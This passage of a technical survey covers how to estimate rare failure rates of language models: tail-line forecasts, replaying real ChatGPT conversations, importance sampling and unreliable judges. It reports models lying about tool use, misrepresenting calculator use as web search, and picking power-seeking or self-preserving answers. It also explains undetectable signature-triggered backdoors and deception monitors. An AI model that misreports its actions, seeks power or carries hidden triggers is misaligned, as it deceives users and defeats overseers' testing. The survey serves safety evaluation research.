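2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln r(x)), which rises with r(x).
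3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line. One prompt in n reaches the score ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, so the forecast for the worst of n prompts is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose that a sample of 1,000 prompts gives a = −3.32 and b = −13.8. The first two rows below are within the range of the sample, and the last two are forecasts:

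| Number of prompts n | Score ψ(n) | −ln r(x) | r(x) of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.77 | 16 | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | −2.08 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | −1.39 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | −0.69 | 2 | 14% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, n, halves −ln r(x) for the worst prompt. The worst prompt in the sample fails about once in 3,000 attempts, so the worst of 100,000 prompts should fail about once in seven. The same line gives the share of prompts whose failure rate exceeds a chosen threshold. In this example, r(x) exceeds 10% for about one prompt in 63,000.

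Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when every prompt gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. For example, it is 63% for 10,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types. If it is the Gumbel type, the line in step 3 becomes straight at high scores. Jones and colleagues expect this type by analogy with how a model's loss falls during training. Since the analogy doesn't prove this, the method depends on how well the line fits real data.

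### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. For each request, a model wrote 100,000 prompts designed to obtain it. r(x) was usually the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating this takes only one model run. The table compares the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Each error is the geometric mean of the factors by which forecasts were too high or too low.

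| Forecast | Prompts in sample | Prompts in deployment | Error, line through top ten | Error, normal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(x) of the worst prompt | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 100–1,000 | – | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 19 | 330 |

The average error for the worst prompt fell from a factor of about 105 with 100 prompts to 22 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. The overall average error was a factor of 47, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal fit.

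A more realistic test counted any answer that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, while the highest value seen in the sample was off by a factor of 3. When the worst prompt was below 50% in the sample but above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

This version takes much more computation because r(x) has to be estimated from repeated answers. At 100 answers per prompt, a sample of 1,000 prompts requires 100,000 answers. Only the ten highest scores matter, so Jones and colleagues suggest abandoning unpromising prompts early or estimating r(x) by importance sampling. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) also recommends repeated answers, because models with similar scores on a few answers per prompt can have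 very different failure rates.

The method also worked on prompts that nobody had designed to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a legal assistant, and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecast of the worst system prompt's rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was off by 0.05 on average. When no system prompt in the sample had a rate above 0.5, the error was 0.14.

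### When the sample lacks a kind of failure

A forecast for capability damage could replace r(x) with the drop in success rate from the base model to the modified one. The most useful result would then be the share of prompts whose drop exceeds a threshold, since this share is close to the damage probability p. But the forecast assumes that the worst prompts in deployment continue the pattern in the sample.

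Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate the forecast error into three main parts:

- **Noise.** The ten highest scores vary from sample to sample. With the usual way of fitting the line, this also makes the forecast too high on average. For a perfectly straight tail and the sample sizes in one of their tests, the average forecast matched the worst of 2.7 times as many prompts as intended.
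- **Curvature.** If the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can be too high or too low.
- **A missing kind of prompt.** If deployment contains a rare, high-risk kind of prompt that the sample lacks, the line describes only the other prompts and the forecast is too low.

If a fraction ε of prompts belongs to the rare kind, the probability that a sample of M prompts misses it and a deployment of N prompts contains it is

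(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

Suppose that unlearning has destroyed a model's knowledge of one tax rule, which affects one prompt in 100,000, and left everything else intact. With 1,000 prompts in the sample and a million in deployment, there is a 99% chance that the damage appears in deployment but not in the sample. The damage doesn't affect the model's answers about cooking or history, so no formula applied to those answers could predict it. Forecasting is more promising when damage tapers off gradually across related subjects, because many prompts then show a small loss.

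The problem also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models tested, by factors of 5 to 246. These factors are for the deployment size at which each model's forecast was worst, so typical errors were smaller. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

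Jones and colleagues found underestimates in only a third of cases. One likely reason for the difference is that they generated each prompt set by giving one instruction to one model, whereas real users write many kinds of prompts.

### Training a model to fail predictably

If common prompts contain no information about rare ones, the remaining option is to change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune it so that the line becomes accurate:

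1. Split a set of prompts at random into a small sample and a large simulated deployment.
2. Fit the line to the sample and forecast the highest scores in the simulated deployment.
3. Adjust the model's weights to reduce Σ wⱼ × (forecastⱼ − actualⱼ)², where j runs over the deployment prompts rarer than any in the sample and wⱼ sets how much each one counts.
4. Repeat with a new random split.

A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous. In a trial with a fixed split and no safeguards, the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a prompt's score and penalises changes to the model's output probabilities.

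In the main language model test, Qwen3-0.6B had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 almost always contained at least one. On new passwords, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which means the error itself fell by a factor of about 8. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, which leaves a developer with little need for a forecast.

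A gentler version keeps the scores closer to their original values and is a better test. On real toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

Training requires scores for deployment-sized sets of prompts, in this case 24 sets of 2,300, or about 55,000 prompts. A developer with that many scored prompts could look for the worst prompt directly. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore expect the method to be most useful to developers who repeatedly need forecasts for new, small sets.

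The training can also damage capabilities. In earlier runs on real prompts, the main method improved all 12 forecasts, but the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks. The check on ordinary prompts missed this because it compared only the first generated token, which opens the model's hidden reasoning rather than its reply.

Ordinary fine-tuning could also make forecasts less accurate. If it makes common prompts safer but leaves a rare kind unchanged, the forecast line falls even though the worst prompt is as risky as before. In the same experiments, training aimed only at reducing offensive words made the forecast less accurate in 4 of 12 runs, but this is weak evidence because those models' replies had also collapsed. Schwarzer and Niekum did not test unlearning or fine-tuning for an ordinary task. A developer would still be unwise to assume that a forecast checked on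 the base model remains accurate for the modified one.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's method relies on realistic prompts instead of extrapolation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. A judge model labels the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of answers with each label is the forecast rate for that misbehaviour. This is Monte Carlo sampling with a reference distribution close to actual use.

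The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, coding sessions, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore provide little evidence about those uses.

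After each release, the researchers applied the same judge to real conversations with the new model. Across three releases, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed the forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 answers:

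| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the browser as a calculator but presents this as a web search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, and the rate tripled rather than falling as predicted.

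Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. But for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer to the actual rate than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. For changes of that size in disallowed content across the three releases, the forecasts were right about the direction in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble before, were right in 7.

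To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates still differed from the real ones, which shows that the simulated environment did not fully match the real service. This mismatch caused most of the largest errors. Using conversations from an older model would, by itself, have caused an error of at most about a factor of 2.5.

Outside researchers can use WildChat instead of private conversations, with some loss of accuracy. The average error across the three releases was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own data.

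OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The earlier releases each supplied about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour at that rate would appear about once. By the rule of three, a sample of that size with no failures is still compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 67,000. The forecast for extremist content was probably based on two or three answers.

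Detecting an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations and an allowance for several new kinds of misbehaviour, the detection threshold was about 1 in 35,000. To find rarer failures, they suggest importance sampling, which would replay more of the suspicious conversations.

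Replayed conversations would also suit a search for capability damage, because the log already contains the old model's answer to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour rather than lost ability. A developer looking for lost ability would also need to replay the conversations with the old model, because the simulated environment can itself cause apparent losses.

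## When a probability estimate carries over to text

A failure probability is specific to the input distribution used to estimate it, and few of the distributions in the earlier cases resemble what users type. The table compares the cases, with "direct count" meaning Monte Carlo sampling.

| Case | What varies | Reference distribution | Graded score | Access needed | Lowest rate checked by direct count | Old and new model compared |
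|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge holes (Ko and colleagues) | Prompt | None | Judge's grade | Prompts and answers | No rate estimated | Yes, after the search |
| Collision avoidance (Lee and colleagues) | Pilots' manoeuvres | Model of pilots' behaviour | Miss distance | Simulator | No rate estimated | Yes, during the search |
| Simulated driving (O'Kelly and colleagues) | About 500 numbers | Recorded traffic | Time to collision | Simulator and input probabilities | 1.2 × 10^-5 | No |
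| Maths templates (Kim and colleagues) | Slot values and answers | Uniform | None | Answers | 2 × 10^-4 | No |
| Rare next tokens (Wu and Hilton) | Prompt | Eight artificial ones | Target's logit | Weights | 10^-9 | No |
| Random prompts (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompt, built from 200 numbers | Set by a surrogate model | Length or repetition | Prompts and answers | About 4 × 10^-4 or higher | No |
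| PosteriorBench (Xun and colleagues) | Answer | The model's own | None | Token probabilities | 10^-5 | No |
| Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Answer | The model's own | Target token's probability | Weights | 10^-9, calculated rather than counted | No |
| Fine-tuned code (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Answer | Each model's own | None | Both models' token probabilities | A few in 100,000 | Yes, for failures that training suppressed |
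| Forecasts (Jones and colleagues) | Prompt and answer | Prompts that a model wrote | Failure rate of each prompt | Repeated answers or token probabilities | Worst of 90,000 prompts | No |
| Replayed conversations (Williams and colleagues) | Prompt and answer | Real conversations | None | Conversation log | Below 5 × 10^-5 | Overall rates only |

Only Wu and Hilton counted events as rare as one in a billion, and they used nonsense prompts and models with at most four layers. The only case with real conversations used ordinary random sampling. None of these studies used importance sampling or splitting to estimate how often a modified model fails on real prompts that the base model answers well.

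### How many samples a proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples importance sampling takes. For a rare failure, the number is roughly

n ≈ exp(D), with D = the average of ln(p_S(y)/q(y)) over true failures y.

As before, q is the proposal and p_S is the reference distribution restricted to failures. This is the rule that Xun and colleagues cite, with the hit rate included in the divergence D, which is measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The formula compares the two distributions only on failures, so it doesn't matter how the proposal divides its remaining probability among harmless cases.

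If the proposal q is the reference distribution itself, every failure is 1/p times as probable under p_S as under q, where p is the failure probability. D is then ln(1/p), and n is 1/p, the usual number of samples needed to see one failure by Monte Carlo sampling. A proposal needs fewer samples than this only if its D is below ln(1/p), which is 11.5 nats for a failure rate of 10^-5 and 20.7 nats for 10^-9.

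In text, the divergence can quickly use up this allowance because it adds up over tokens. Suppose the model's failing answers are 200 tokens long, and each position holds one of two words, the first 72% of the time and the second 28%. A proposal that uses both words equally often differs from these answers by 0.1 nats per token. That adds up to 20 nats over the whole answer, and e^20 is about 5 × 10^8. For a failure rate of 10^-5, this proposal would need thousands of times more samples than random sampling.

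Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove that the estimate is reliable only if the number of samples n is much larger than the ratio p_S(y)/q(y) for almost all true failures. In the two-word example, the logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of 6 nats. About half of the failures have a ratio above e^20, so an estimate from e^20, or 5 × 10^8, samples would typically miss about half of the failure probability. Including 98% of it would take at least e^32, or 8 × 10^13, samples.

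The same condition explains why 700 samples were too few in the earlier example with English and French answers. The ratio for the French failures is 500,000, so the sample has to be much larger than that.

Other rules are based on the variance of the weights and require far more samples. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues proved that a sample well above 1 + χ² is enough, where χ² measures how much the weights vary. In the two-word example, 1 + χ² is about 2 × 10^15. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), a sample of about this size is also necessary for accuracy in the worst case. Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that a rule based on variance often requires many more samples than a good estimate needs. The variance includes enormous weights that are too rare to appear in a typical sample.

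For planning a test, the most useful formula may be one that Yang and colleagues derive, because it separates two causes of error:

relative error² = [(1 + χ²)/r − 1]/n.

The hit rate r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail, and χ² now covers only the weights of those failures. With a hit rate of 10% and χ² = 9, a relative error of 10% requires 9,900 samples. Raising the hit rate to 50% reduces this to 1,900, but only if χ² stays the same. A proposal that gains hits by repeating the easiest failures raises χ². As in the French example, the increase doesn't show in its sample.

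### Reducing the divergence

One remedy is to stop multiplying ratios once the tokens so far determine whether the answer fails. If the first 30 tokens determine this, the ratios for the remaining tokens average exactly 1 and can be left out. For a 200-token answer at 0.1 nats per token, this reduces the divergence from 20 nats to 3. The remedy works for a forbidden function call near the start of a program, but not for an argument whose conclusion depends on its last sentence.

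Another option is to let the original model finish the answer, as Angell and colleagues did. Suppose that the proposal writes the first 20 tokens, contributing 2 nats to the divergence, and that the original model then fails in a tenth of its continuations. Because only a tenth fail, the divergence grows by ln(10), or 2.3 nats. The total of 4.3 nats corresponds to about 74 samples for a rough estimate. When Xun and colleagues combined proposals with the original model, the proposals with the largest divergences generally improved the most, which suggests that they had shifted the model's outputs too far.

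A third option is to move towards the failures in stages. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends this approach, called tempering, when a single large step would need more samples than a developer can collect. Ten stages of 2 nats each would need about 10 × e², or 74, samples in the ideal case, compared with 5 × 10^8 for one step of 20 nats. The actual number is higher because each stage needs enough samples to represent all the important kinds of failure. The developer also has to define the intermediate stages between ordinary cases and failures, which multilevel splitting does with a graded score.

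Templates avoid this problem because they involve few random choices. The harvest problem has six slots, so the divergence is a sum of six terms, regardless of the problem's length in tokens.

When the prompts vary, the weights also depend on a model of what users type. If that model makes every token of a 50-token prompt 10% too probable, the weight is too large by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117. Drawing more samples does not correct this error. In the tests with random prompts, changing the surrogate changed the estimate by a factor of up to 59. Drawing prompts from a log of real use avoids the calculation, but random sampling then limits how rare a failure the developer can measure.

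### Failures with nothing leading up to them

A graded score helps a search only if it rises before the search reaches a failure. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and fails on exactly one ten-token sequence. If a score shows how many of the leading tokens are right, a search can find them one at a time, in at most about 500,000 attempts (10 × 50,257). If the only signal is whether the model failed, there are about 10^47 sequences to search, and reinforcement learning, splitting and the cross-entropy method have no advantage over trying sequences at random.

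Gemini's failures on 35 × 43 come close to this, because its results on neighbouring products showed no sign of them. Kim and colleagues could still find them because the product appears in one problem out of 540. If each number had 1,000 possible values, the product would appear in one problem out of a million, and a sample of 100,000 problems would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

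Guided search does not work when failures are isolated, but isolation has no effect on random sampling from the reference distribution. If one in 100,000 users asks about a damaged fact, random sampling takes 100,000 draws on average to reach that question, whether or not similar questions fail. Random sampling would probably never produce the single ten-token sequence, but that sequence would add almost nothing to the failure probability in ordinary use.

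Damage from further training may rarely be so isolated. Zhang and colleagues found that false updates spread to linked facts, and Ko and colleagues found many failures on questions near the forgotten material. A developer with access to token probabilities can also see a right answer becoming less likely before the model starts giving a wrong one, while the same failure looks isolated to a developer who sees only the final answers.

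### Triggers that no outside test can find

A person can hide a failure so that it is practically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove this for classifiers, using digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

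Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor in which an attacker adds a signature check to the model. The model changes its output only if one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. A tester who found an input on which the old and new models differ would have forged a signature, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible. Comparing the two models' outputs therefore doesn't help, however many inputs the tester tries. For one training method, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who can inspect the weights and the training data.

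The result rules out any general guarantee, based only on testing a model's answers, that the model has no hidden failures. It doesn't mean that accidental damage is equally hard to find, because nothing in ordinary fine-tuning favors a signature check. An accurate failure probability can also miss this danger. Ordinary users would almost never type a valid signature, so the probability in normal use is close to zero, but the attacker can cause the failure at will.

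### When the judge errs more often than the model

Rare failures make even a good judge unreliable. Suppose a model fails in one answer out of 100,000, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one good answer out of 1,000. Among a million answers, it flags 10 real failures and about 1,000 good answers. Only 1% of the flags are real, and the estimated failure rate is about 100 times too high.

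False alarms can also inflate published rates. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's safety report on its o1 model, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts, or 170 answers. If the monitor's false-alarm rate were 0.1%, about 100 of those flags would be false.

Importance sampling does not remove the judge's false alarms, because its weights restore every kind of answer to its original share, including the good answers that the judge wrongly flags. With the judge above, the estimate converges on 0.101% instead of the true 0.001%. In a small sample, the estimate may look much more accurate, because a proposal that concentrates on failures seldom produces good answers. But when the judge wrongly flags a good answer, that answer's weight can be large enough to dominate the estimate.

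For common failures, a small set of trusted labels can correct the judge. Suppose that the judge flags 5% of 100,000 answers, and that experts then label 1,000 answers drawn at random from the same set. They find that the judge wrongly flagged 20 and missed 5. The corrected rate is

5% − 2% + 0.5% = 3.5%,

with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The correction requires no assumption about why the judge makes mistakes, as long as the experts are right and their sample is random.

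Subtracting the estimated false alarms is too imprecise when failures are rare. At a false-alarm rate of 10^-3, a sample of 1,000 trusted labels contains about one false alarm, give or take one, so the correction has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is 100 times the failure rate in the first example. The developer would need about a billion trusted labels to reduce that error to 10% of the failure rate.

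Checking every flagged answer takes far fewer trusted labels. In the example, about 1,010 would be enough to identify the 10 real failures. This removes the false alarms but would not find failures that a less perfect judge missed. If experts also check 3,000 random unflagged answers and find no failures, then by the rule of three the miss rate could still be as high as 10^-3, or 1,000 missed failures in the million answers.

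A developer can use known failures to estimate how many failures the judge misses. If the judge catches 80 of 100 known failures, the developer can divide the confirmed rate by 0.8. This correction is only right if the known failures resemble the unknown ones. For example, a judge that reliably recognises gibberish may still accept a fluent answer with a wrong tax rate.

A second judge can reduce the number of flags experts need to check. If its false-alarm rate is also 10^-3 and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, both will wrongly flag only about one answer in a million. In practice, the same odd phrasing may trigger false alarms from both judges. If the second repeats half of the first's false alarms, 500 remain, compared with 10 real failures.

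The judge can also skip any prompt on which the base and modified models give the same final answer, because the modified model has lost nothing there. If the answers agree on 90% of prompts, a false-alarm rate of 10^-3 on the rest produces about 100 false alarms per million prompts instead of 1,000. This works best for short answers, because two long ones are rarely identical even if both are correct.

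### An audit of an unlearned model

Suppose that a developer has made a model forget a set of hazardous virology texts and wants to know how often users will notice other damage. The reference distribution is a random draw from a log of a million recent questions. The audit has four steps:

1. A search like that of Ko and colleagues finds many harmless questions about vaccine storage that the unlearned model answers badly.
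2. The developer writes a rule that recognises such questions and applies it to the log. It selects 200 questions, or 0.02% of use.
3. Both models answer all 200. Experts confirm damage on 60 of them, or 30%.
4. Both models answer 3,000 random questions from the rest of the log, and experts find no damage.

The developer must set the rule before seeing any answers to the logged questions. Narrowing it afterwards to the questions that failed would inflate the cluster's damage rate. The developer must also run both models repeatedly on every question that shows an apparent loss, because at the 0.65% loss rate that Kübler and colleagues measured for an unchanged model, the 3,000 questions would show about 20 losses even without any damage.

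| Part of the log | Share of use | Questions tested | Damaged | Estimated contribution to p | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine storage | 0.02% | 200 | 60 | 6 × 10^-5 | 7.4 × 10^-5 |
| Everything else | 99.98% | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 10^-3 |

The cluster contributes 0.0002 × 0.3 = 6 × 10^-5 to the damage probability. At a million questions a day, that is about 60 damaged answers, and the rest of the log could contribute up to 1,000 more. Adding the two upper limits gives about 1.1 × 10^-3, although a strict 95% limit on the total would be slightly higher because either part could exceed its own limit. Kim and colleagues use 99% intervals, which raise the limit from a clean sample of n from 3/n to 5.3/n. The limit for the rest of the log would then be 1.8 × 10^-3.

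Without the search, the developer would probably have tested 3,000 random questions, found no damage and reported an upper limit of 10^-3. The search raised the known minimum from zero to about 6 × 10^-5 and left the upper limit almost unchanged. Repairing the vaccine answers would remove the known damage, but the rest of the log could still contain 17 times as much damage. The repair would also produce another modified model, which would need its own audit. When Ko and colleagues repaired the holes they had found, a new search found others.

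Finding no further clusters would be more informative if the developer knew how often the search finds damage that exists. To measure this, the developer could plant damage by training copies of the model to give wrong answers on 20 chosen subjects, then run the search without revealing which ones. If the search found 18, the developer would know that it usually finds damage of that kind. The test would be much less informative about isolated failures, or about subjects that the search policy never covers.

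Extra testing near the forgotten material also barely lowers the upper limit. If 1% of users' questions concern biology, 3,000 clean answers to biology questions cap their contribution at 10^-5, but the other 99% of questions can still contribute almost 10^-3. To lower the total to about 10^-4, the developer has to deal with the known cluster and then find no damage in about 30,000 random questions from the whole remainder.

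At 100 answers a second, both models can answer all 30,000 questions in about ten minutes. Judging the answers is harder, because a judge with a false-alarm rate of 10^-3 flags about 30 good answers for experts to check. The limit also assumes that the judge misses no damage, and confirming that to the same standard would take trusted labels on all 30,000 questions.
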